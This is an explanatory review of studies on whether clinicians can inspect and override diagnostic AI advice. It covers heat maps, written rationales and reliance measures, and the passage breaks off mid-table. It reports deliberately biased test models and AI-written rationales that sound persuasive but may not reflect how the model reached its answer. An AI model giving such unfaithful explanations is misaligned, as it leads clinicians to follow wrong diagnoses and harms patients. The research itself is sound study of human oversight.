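# Can clinicians inspect and override a diagnostic AI's reasoning? Evidence from studies of doctors and AI working together

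## How a clinician can inspect AI advice, and how studies measure whether it helps

Diagnostic AI systems take in a patient's scan, photograph, test results or written history and return a diagnosis, a risk score or a measurement. Usually a clinician sees that output and makes the final decision. Developers often add an explanation because they believe a clinician who can inspect the reasons for a diagnosis can reject it when the reasons are bad. Most experiments that test this belief on real users date from 2019 or later.

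A sonographer dating a pregnancy might judge by eye from an ultrasound image that the fetus is 27 weeks old, while an AI model estimates 30 weeks. Next to the model's estimate, the screen shows parts of older scans that resemble parts of the new one, with coloured overlays marking the matching areas. The model bases its estimate on the resemblance between this fetus and earlier fetuses of about 30 weeks. The sonographer can keep 27, accept 30 or choose an age in between. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a system of this kind with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor in specialist training, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025).

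AI advice is the model's diagnosis, score or estimate, and an explanation is anything that appears with the advice to show why the model gave it. A clinician overrides the advice when their final decision departs from it. Over-reliance, also known as automation bias, is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right, or better than one's own judgement, and rejecting it otherwise. Nicolson and colleagues treat trust as an attitude towards the model and reliance as a behaviour, so a clinician may report high trust in a model but rely on it little.

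For numerical estimates, researchers often compute the weight of advice, which is the distance the clinician moved divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. A sonographer who changes an estimate of gestational age from 27 to 29 weeks after seeing the model's estimate of 30 has a weight of two thirds. This measures only how much the advice influenced the clinician, so to judge whether the influence was good, Nicolson and colleagues compare the error in the clinician's first estimate with the error in the model's. If the true age is 31 weeks, the model was closer and relying on it was appropriate. If the true age is 27 weeks, the first estimate was correct and the same change was over-reliance.

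### What the screen can show

Clinical experiments use five kinds of explanation. A heat map, also called a saliency map, is a colour overlay marking the image regions that most affected the model's output. A similar-case explanation shows all or part of a past patient's image beside the new image. A list of contributing factors ranks inputs such as age or a laboratory value by how much each raised or lowered a risk score. Named findings are signs that clinicians already use, such as the spiky margin of a lung nodule, shown on screen as the basis for the diagnosis. A written rationale is a prose argument for the diagnosis, now usually generated by a language model.

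Heat maps have been studied the most. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 used attribution methods, which include heat maps, 11 used similar cases or other examples, and six used named concepts.

These formats also differ in where the explanation comes from. A post hoc explanation comes from a second calculation, run afterward on a model that was not designed for people to understand. Most heat maps are post hoc. In an inherently interpretable model, the displayed reasoning is the calculation that produces the output. The pregnancy-dating model is of this type because it makes its estimate by comparing parts of the new scan with parts of scans from its training. The format alone does not show which type an explanation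 is, because a developer could also have an opaque model make the estimate and then search an archive for similar scans. The sonographer might not be able to tell the two screens apart.

Written rationales need particular care because they read like reasoning. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for clinicians by Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Aktas, warns that a rationale may be a plausible story written after the fact, with no reliable connection to how the model reached its answer. The review recommends judging separately whether a rationale is clinically useful, factually accurate, grounded in the patient's data and faithful to how the model made its prediction.

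### Four conditions for catching a wrong diagnosis

An explanation can help a clinician catch a model's errors only if four conditions hold. It must reflect what the model computed, the clinician must understand it, it must look different when the model is wrong than when the model is right, and the clinician must act on that difference.

An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches the model's computation. Clinicians cannot see fidelity on a screen, but they can judge plausibility, meaning whether the explanation fits medical knowledge. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, some models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) learned to detect the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heat map from such a model would highlight the drain, which would look wrong to a clinician and alert them to the fault. A map that highlighted the edge of the lung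 would look right and hide the fault. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* also describes a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who progressively replaced a model's learned parameters with random values. Several widely used heat-map methods still produced similar maps, which suggests that the maps depended more on edges and textures in the image than on what the model had learned.

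Clinicians' own reports are a poor guide to how well they understand an AI's explanations. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists worked with six types of explanation and often overstated how much they had understood. Even so, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found that 33 of 82 user studies assessed understanding, and that 17 of these relied on self-report alone. They also distinguish understanding the explanation from understanding the model. In one study they cite, most domain experts found the graphics easy to read, but the graphics did not make clear to them how the model worked.

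Few studies examine whether explanations differ between right and wrong outputs. The nearest property in the framework of Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues is contrastivity, the extent to which the reasons for one outcome differ from those for another. Only three of the 82 studies touch on it. A heat map can be faithful and clear without differing between right and wrong outputs. If a chest X-ray model relies on the lungs and heart in every film, its map will cover them in every film, including the ones the model gets wrong.

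Even an informative difference helps only if the clinician acts on it. In a study that Ud Din and colleagues highlight for its realism, researchers added a model with heat maps to an emergency department's routine reading of chest X-rays for COVID-19. The 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. They may have misread the maps, ignored them or seen no reason to reconsider, but the unchanged diagnoses alone do not show which.

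### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a doctor and an AI judge the same 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. Both are right in 60 cases, only the doctor is right in 10, only the AI is right in 20, and neither is right in the last 10. Alone, the doctor scores 70 and the AI 80. A doctor who chose perfectly between the two answers would score 90, because both answers are wrong in the last 10 cases. Any score above 80 would be complementarity, meaning that the clinician and AI together do better than either does alone.

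Three hypothetical doctors with this same starting record now see the advice and revise their answers. We assume that they keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, so they can make changes only in the 30 cases where they and the AI disagree.

| | Good corrections accepted (of 20) | Own right answers kept (of 10) | Right answers given up | Final score | Final agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
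| Doctor A | 16 | 5 | 5 | 81 | 91 |
| Doctor B | 19 | 2 | 8 | 81 | 97 |
| Doctor C | 16 | 8 | 2 | 84 | 88 |

Doctors A and B both finish at 81, one point above the AI, but B shows more over-reliance, having abandoned eight correct diagnoses to A's five. Doctor C accepted no more good corrections than A and scored three points higher only by keeping more correct diagnoses. An explanation that worked as its designers hope would move Doctor A's results toward C's. If it only made the advice more persuasive, A's results would look like B's, and a study that measured only accuracy would show no change. Total accuracy doesn't show whether doctors are catching the AI's errors. Agreement with the AI is a worse measure, since it is highest for B and lowest for C.

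To beat the AI alone, as complementarity requires, a doctor must keep more right answers against wrong advice than he or she rejects good corrections. The counts are 5 against 4 for Doctor A, 2 against 1 for Doctor B and 8 against 4 for Doctor C. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out the general conditions from the eight possible combinations of right and wrong first answer, advice and final decision. In its account, too, the gain depends on each partner being able to correct the other's errors.

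Two rates provide information that the total leaves out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, traces them to a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is the share of good corrections that the person accepts. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps a right answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Doctor A scores 80% and 50%, Doctor B 95% and 20%, and Doctor C 80% on both. An older convention measures over-reliance across all wrong advice, including the ten cases in which the doctor was wrong from the start. Under that convention, Doctor A follows wrong advice in 15 of 20 cases, or 75%, whereas under the newer one, A gives up right answers in 5 of 10. Both figures describe the same behaviour, so over-reliance percentages from different studies are comparable only if their denominators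 match.

The pattern also occurs in real data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, found that adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. The improvement must therefore have come from cases where the advice was right. A reader who saw only the overall increase could easily mistake it for evidence that explanations help people spot errors.

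### The comparisons a study needs

Most experiments on diagnostic AI are reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases with and without AI, or vignette studies, which use written or illustrated patient cases. To test whether an explanation helps in either format, researchers need results for clinicians alone, clinicians with advice only, clinicians with advice and an explanation, and the AI alone. They also need enough cases in which the AI is wrong.

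Researchers use the unaided result to see what the advice changed. In a human-first design, each clinician commits to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so researchers can sort every case as in the worked example. In an AI-first design, the clinician sees the advice before committing, so the unaided result has to come from another session or from other clinicians. Researchers can still compare average accuracy, but they can't tell which correct answers a given clinician would have reached alone but abandoned after seeing the advice. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded a first answer before showing the advice.

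The advice-only arm is a group or stage that sees the AI advice without an explanation, so researchers can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. In one study summarised by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction plus a heat map. Accuracy therefore rose 5.2 points with the prediction alone, and the further 0.8-point rise with the heat map was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that the surgeons changed after seeing the heat map, 31% were changes for the worse. The review counts this study among the 23 out of 34 that showed a positive effect on decisions, so that count does not measure what explanations add.

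Researchers can separate the two effects by using different groups of clinicians or by revealing information to the same clinicians in stages. Nicolson and colleagues used three stages (image alone, image with estimate, image with estimate and explanation), and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar staged reveal. Stages let researchers compare each clinician with himself or herself, which matters when clinicians vary widely. The drawback is that if the explanation always comes last, clinicians see it when they have had the most practice and, where the cases repeat, when they have already looked at each one.

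Any claim about complementarity requires results for the AI alone, which many studies leave out. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 88 studies of diagnostic interpretation published between 2015 and October 2025. Sixty-seven compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of those also reported the AI's results alone. Without those results, the other 31 can show that AI helped clinicians but not that the clinicians added anything to the AI.

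The hardest requirement to meet is including enough wrong advice, because a good model makes few mistakes. In the worked example, Doctor A and Doctor C differ on only three cases out of 100. With the same proportions, a study of 25 scans, like the neurosurgeons' study, would give a doctor only two or three chances to abandon a right answer. Researchers can add cases with wrong advice, but participants then see a less reliable model than they would in practice, and they may adjust to it. Strong and colleagues note studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw the model err, even though its performance stayed within the expected range.

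### How often studies measure accuracy, trust and decisions together

Few studies measure clinicians' performance, attitudes and actions together. In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirty-three measured performance, usually accuracy. Twenty measured attitudes such as trust, and 18 measured actions, such as whether clinicians agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Five studies (11%) measured all three. Only two reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

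In that literature, five studies found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that explanations worsened it. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for trust that matches the model's performance relative to the clinician's, instead of aiming for more trust. This again requires separate results for the clinician, the AI and the two together.

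The other 2025 review is broader, and the studies it covers lean even more towards measuring opinion. Of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues coded, 31 measured trust, 23 measured how well users performed the task and two measured reliance. Their search ended in May 2024, so it missed the newest experiments. In more recent counts, a larger share of studies measure decisions, but the share that measure errors is little higher. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 36 assessed trust and 36 assessed decisions or accuracy. The same review places 21 of the 51 at levels of evidence that involve no diagnostic task or other measure of behaviour. At least six of those 21 must also be among the 36 counted as assessing decisions or accuracy, so the label "decision-making" must include some studies in which no clinician made a diagnosis under test conditions.

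Eleven of those 51 studies considered whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong advice, and six tested it explicitly. Of those six, two had favourable results, two had unfavourable results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. For trust, 24 of 33 explicit tests were favourable, but an explanation that raises trust in all of a model's advice will do well on such a test whether or not the model is reliable.

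Better measures exist, though researchers have developed them mostly outside medicine. All 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis measured appropriate reliance objectively, but in 20 of them the participants were novices, typically lay people or crowd workers.

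## Heat maps from a deliberately biased model, shown to hospital clinicians

US and EU regulators expect clinicians to be able to examine AI advice and reject it. Between April 2022 and January 2023, a team at the University of Michigan tested whether hospital clinicians could do this. The researchers built models with a deliberate flaw that was clearly visible in the heat maps.

### What US and EU rules expect

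In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can review its advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 29 January, explains four legal criteria. Software that meets all four is not a device. The fourth requires developers to intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, data, method and validation results in plain language, and that the output show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. The guidance is not binding, and it mentions usability testing only as something developers may need in some cases.

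The FDA bases part of this reasoning on automation bias, which it expects to increase when people must act quickly. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review.

A model that reads chest X-rays cannot use this exemption, whatever it displays, because another criterion rules out software that analyses medical images. It remains a device under FDA oversight. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes these principles as nonbinding too, and says they stress communicating a model's intended use, performance and limitations.

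Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals more directly with overriding. It covers high-risk systems, which include many AI-enabled medical devices. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect anomalies and interpret their output correctly. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the output. The article mentions interpretation tools but does not require a particular type of explanation. Medical devices do not have to comply yet. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

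Both texts concern what clinicians should be able to do, so a product could satisfy either one even if its users still followed wrong advice.

### How software computes a heat map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most common ways to produce a heat map in radiology. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed it for convolutional neural networks, image models whose layers scan a picture for patterns. The last scanning layer produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.

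The software first runs the model as usual and takes its score for a single diagnosis, such as pneumonia. It then works backward to find the gradients, which measure how much that score would change if the value in each grid cell of each feature map rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over a feature map gives one weight for that pattern. The software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero, so the heat in a cell is max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …), where A is the strength of a pattern in that cell and w is its weight. Finally, it stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

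The invented numbers below show how a network calculates a pneumonia score from three patterns. A real network has hundreds of unnamed patterns.

| Grid cell | Hazy patch (weight 0.6) | Bone edge (weight 0.2) | Clear lung (weight −0.5) | Weighted total | Heat shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left lung | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spine | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Upper right lung | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1.8 | 0 |

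The clinician sees a bright lower left lung, a faint spine and nothing over the upper right lung. The upper right lung mattered almost as much as the lower left, but as evidence against pneumonia, and the last step in calculating the heat map removed it. The heat map also adds all the patterns together, so a clinician cannot tell whether the bright area reflects a hazy patch, a bone edge or something else.

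A heat map shows which parts of the image affected the score, but not how the model interpreted them. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the lower lungs, one with infection and the other with fluid. If a model misclassifies fluid as infection, its heat map for pneumonia may cover exactly the area a doctor would examine. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the same problem with a photograph of a cat. Their map locates the cat but is too coarse to show why the network labelled it "tiger cat". The grid in their networks was 14 by 14 cells, so each cell would span 2.5 centimetres on a chest film 35 centimetres wide.

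Their remedy was Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a sharper one from a method called guided backpropagation to pick out details such as the cat's stripes. But it failed the test with random parameter values that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their training images, and guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Plain Grad-CAM passed both tests. Passing is a minimum requirement, because it shows that a map depends on what the model learned but not that a clinician can use the map to find an error.

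Even maps that depend on the model often miss the disease. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a mammography study that checked whether the hottest point of each map fell inside the lesion that experts had marked. Grad-CAM scored 0.41 and two variants scored 0.30 and 0.35, where 1 would mean a hit every time. A miss may mean that the map is inaccurate or that the model relied on something outside the lesion, and a clinician looking at the screen cannot tell which. The same review reports that 179 of 490 radiology studies of deep learning from 2016 to early 2021 included some form of explanation, but only one of the 179 formally measured its quality.

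Some evidence supports using heat maps to check models. In user studies by Selvaraju and colleagues, Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answers. But choosing the better of two networks is a different task from deciding whether to believe a single prediction about a patient.

### The experiment with 457 clinicians

A heat map is most likely to expose an error when it highlights a region unrelated to the disease. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately created this situation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and 457 of them completed at least one vignette after randomization. The researchers assigned 226 of these clinicians to see AI advice with heat maps and 231 to see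 the advice alone.

Each of the nine vignettes described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants separately judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were to be causes. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, the first two vignettes came without AI to establish a baseline, the next six came with it, and the last offered advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a systematically biased one.

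At baseline, clinicians were right in 73.0% of assessments.

| AI advice | Change from baseline (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no heat map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard, with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased, no heat map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased, with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each clinician made nine assessments across the three biased vignettes, so a fall of 11.3 points in accuracy is about one extra mistake per clinician. Most of the fall came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have.

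Jabbour and colleagues estimated that heat maps improved clinicians' scores under biased advice by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This range includes both a modest benefit and a small harm. A full recovery is unlikely, because even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points below their unaided score. With standard advice, scores were 1.5 points higher when heat maps were shown, but the intervals with and without them overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

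Comparison with the advice-only arm isolates the effect of the heat maps. But baseline accuracy was measured on different vignettes, and clinicians saw the AI's output before giving their own answers, so the results cannot show which cases individual clinicians got wrong but would have gotten right without the AI.

### Why clinicians followed a model that relied on bone

One of the biased models gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team had trained it to predict age from the X-ray and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Low bone density is a sign of age, and in the published example the heat map covers the collarbones, the other chest bones and the spine. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. The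 standard model's map for a patient who did have pneumonia covers part of the lung. Michael Sjoding, one of the study's senior authors, told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that another biased model assigned heart failure to overweight patients and that its heat map marked body fat.

These maps showed what the model had used, and they looked different from a working model's maps. Clinicians still had to understand the difference and act on it.

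The sensible response to a heat map that highlighted the skeleton was to set the model's advice aside and diagnose the patient unaided. Clinicians did not need to conclude the opposite of what the model advised, because a model that detects only age will sometimes be right. An 80-year-old with respiratory failure, for example, may well have pneumonia. If clinicians had set the advice aside every time, they should have scored close to their baseline of 73%, but on average they scored nine points below it.

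Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, attributes the failure to clinicians not understanding the heat maps. She says they have to understand both what kind of information a heat map conveys and what the particular map indicates. A clinician who thinks the colours mark the location of the disease, for instance, may be puzzled by a highlighted spine without concluding that the model is faulty. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the result surprised the researchers, who had thought the flaw was obvious.

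Her view has some support, because the participants were clinicians who make treatment decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that other specialists might have understood the explanations better. Radiologists are the most likely to have done so, since they read such images all day. The format of the explanations may also be part of the problem. Ud Din and colleagues describe a randomized study of 118 people that compared counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer, with two methods that mark influential regions. The counterfactual images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts, so the result is only weak evidence about doctors.

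But as in the emergency department study of COVID-19 X-rays, the diagnoses alone do not show whether clinicians misread the maps or ignored them. Pneumonia is also a plausible diagnosis in a very old patient with respiratory failure, so some clinicians may have seen no reason to check the basis for the advice. Asking participants what each map showed and whether it changed their minds would help distinguish these explanations.

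Participants also had little background for interpreting a strange map. According to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 66.7% of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used decision support tools before. To recognise the age-biased model, a clinician had to connect bright bones with bone density, bone density with age, and age with a shortcut in the model. People who had never heard of such shortcuts had little reason to make the last connection. If ignorance were the main reason clinicians followed the biased advice, the third who did know about bias should have resisted it better, and teaching the rest should help.

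Participants saw only six AI vignettes, half of them biased, so the result is a less certain guide to long-term use. They had little opportunity to learn what a normal heat map looks like. A hospital doctor who had seen hundreds of maps highlighting the lungs might immediately notice one highlighting the spine. But if the model is usually right, long use could equally lead doctors to stop looking at the maps.

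The effects of the online format are also uncertain. No real patient depended on the answers, so participants may have been less careful than they would be on a ward. But they also had no emergency to manage, and the FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions suggests that over-reliance would be worse at the bedside. The participants were young, with a median age of 34.

The models date from 2022 or earlier, but their age matters less here than it would in a test of diagnostic ability, because the researchers chose the errors themselves. A newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes of its own, but that is little evidence of whether a clinician would notice the rest.

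### Later results with heat maps and wrong advice

Most later studies also found that heat maps add little protection. Ud Din and colleagues summarise a study in which 35 neurosurgeons gained almost nothing from seeing a heat map in addition to the AI's prediction. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, showed participants the heat map before the AI's diagnosis. Their accuracy generally fell after they saw the map and rose again once they saw the diagnosis and the model's confidence. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) found that heat maps led physicians to more false diagnoses than any other format it tested, although each physician saw only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis per format.

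Experiments on skin disease are more encouraging about doctors, though not about explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did.

Another approach is to hide doubtful advice instead of explaining it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on the same task of finding the causes of respiratory failure. Withholding harmful predictions reduced the damage from automation bias overall, but clinicians left more patients without treatment they needed. The experiment also assumed a mechanism for identifying harmful predictions, which a hospital would have to build first.

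## Written explanations for radiology images in two experiments that disagree

With a heat map, the doctor has to work out why a region mattered. A written explanation can name the sign, such as a hazy patch in the lower left lung, and connect it to a diagnosis. Two experiments with radiology images reached opposite conclusions about written explanations. In the first, doctors and medical students were more likely to accept wrong advice when it was explained with text than with heat maps. In the second, radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning diagnosed more accurately than those who saw shorter advice, and the researchers concluded that the reasoning had helped the radiologists catch the AI's errors.

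### Eighty chest X-rays with text, heat maps or both

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mainly from the UK and Romania. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 each with AI advice alone, advice plus a heat map, advice plus a written explanation, and advice plus both. For each X-ray, the AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant marked it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The advice was right 70% of the time in all four conditions.

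Participants believed they were using four different models, but one image classifier supplied all the advice, and each film appeared equally often in each set-up. Any difference between set-ups should therefore come from the explanations. However, the study was AI-first and had no condition without AI, so the results can't show whether the advice helped.

The researchers also measured how correct each explanation was, separately from the advice. Three experienced radiologists decided whether the named finding was present and scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. When the advice was wrong, they scored how well the explanation pointed to signs that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis. For example, if the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia but its explanation mentions a hazy patch that really is on the film, the explanation could still score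 well. The score measures whether an explanation is true of the patient, not whether it reflects how the model reached its diagnosis.

Correct explanations usually accompany correct advice. To study the exceptions, Kayser and colleagues chose 80 films from a pool of 160 so that good and bad explanations were both well represented. Mismatches between explanation and advice were therefore probably more common than in ordinary use of the same model.

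### Why readers preferred text but made more mistakes with it

After the last film, participants ranked the four set-ups.

| Set-up | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last | Seconds per film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% | 42.8 |
| Text and heat map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% | 43.1 |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% | 36.0 |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% | 39.6 |

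Text also scored highest on all five qualities in the survey, including transparency and trust. Participants thought the model with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two gave equally accurate advice.

Accuracy across all the films did not differ significantly between the set-ups. Differences appeared when the researchers separated cases by whether the advice was right and whether the explanation was good.

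| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Text against heat map | −6.2 |
| Wrong advice | Text against both together | −7.3 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text against heat map | +6.6 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text against both together | +5.7 |
| Explanation quality matches advice | Both together against no explanation | +6.3 |
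| Explanation quality matches advice | Both together against text | +7.1 |
| Explanation quality matches advice | Both together against heat map | +4.5 |

The last three rows cover only cases where the advice was right and the explanation good, or the advice was wrong and the explanation poor. Participants with text alone had an expected accuracy of 76.5% in these cases, which implies about 84% for those with both explanations. Elsewhere the paper gives the gain from both together as 4.3 points, so its exact size is uncertain.

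Each participant saw about six films with wrong advice per set-up, so a gap of 7.3 points is less than half an extra mistake per person. The gap was larger when the wrong advice came with a comparatively good written explanation, which made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with written explanations and 63.8% on average in the other set-ups. The AI was right 70% of the time, so a perfect reader would have agreed with it that often. Participants with written explanations therefore didn't agree too often overall, but they agreed in too many of the cases where the AI was wrong.

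Kayser and colleagues suggest that text sounds assertive and human, which leads people to overestimate the model. They did not vary the tone of the text, so the experiment doesn't test this idea. When participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the less correct the maps were, apparently because they took a strange map as a warning. The ratings for text showed no such pattern, and participants spent no more time on films with bad explanations than on films with good ones.

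Heat maps did better than text when the advice was wrong, but the paper reports no significant gain over advice alone, so this is fairly weak support for them. Even when explanation quality matched the advice, heat maps were only about two points ahead of no explanation, based on the published gaps. That is compatible with the small, uncertain effect Jabbour and colleagues found with biased models.

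*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* surveyed 33 physicians and students, whose preferences were also a poor guide to diagnostic accuracy. They gave their highest ratings to a written report combined with a box drawn around the abnormality, but with that format 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

### Right advice with a wrong explanation

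An explanation can also lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis. In one case that Kayser and colleagues illustrate, the AI correctly identified aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs) but gave poor reasons for it. Participants who saw the explanations were less accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. Explanations are supposed to let doctors distrust badly supported conclusions, but in this case that distrust led participants to rely too little on the AI.

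Across all mismatched cases (good explanations with wrong advice, or poor explanations with right advice), heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Heat maps and text together lowered it by 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance. Text explanations did less damage when the advice was right, because participants tended to agree with them regardless of their quality, but this tendency lowered accuracy when the advice was wrong.

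Before introducing a system, a hospital could check whether poor explanations reliably indicate wrong advice, by having specialists score a sample of explanations and comparing the scores for right and wrong diagnoses.

The radiologists who set the standard agreed with one another only moderately (kappa between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the "wrong" advice may have been defensible. The researchers also made many comparisons, and some of the differences were no longer statistically significant after they corrected for this. The benefit of combining text with a heat map, when explanation quality matched the advice, remained significant.

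### GPT-4's advice in three formats

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested longer explanations on more experienced readers, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenge, a collection of expert-selected cases. Each case had a short patient history and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

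The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to four groups: 24 worked without AI, 24 saw only a diagnosis from GPT-4, 30 saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 23 saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

The experiment used an early 2024 version of GPT-4, which is now an old model. The article says the radiologists took part in November and December 2025. *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025) reported the same results in a preprint in March 2025, so the experiment must be older than the article states.

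| Format | Doctors' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | +5.0 | −1.8 to +11.8 | 75% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 | −4.0 to +9.0 | 65% for the first item, 80% for all five |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | +5.3 to +19.2 | 80% |

Doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). But the AI's accuracy also differed between formats, because each format came from a separate prompt and GPT-4 did not always reach the same diagnosis. Ranking the three groups of doctors by score gives the same order as ranking the formats by AI accuracy, counting only the first item on the list. The doctors who saw reasoning may therefore have done better partly because the AI's advice was more accurate.

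The "bare" diagnosis averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the reasoning, and the published example mentions the scan findings that support the diagnosis. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing a short explanation with a long one than to comparing advice with and without an explanation.

### Whether the reasoning helped doctors catch errors

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to doctors becoming better at judging whether the AI was correct. If that were so, doctors who saw the AI's reasoning should have followed its wrong advice less often than doctors who saw only its diagnosis. The researchers recorded how often doctors' diagnoses matched the AI's for each combination of right or wrong diagnosis and right or wrong explanation.

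| AI's diagnosis | AI's explanation | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list (first item) | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
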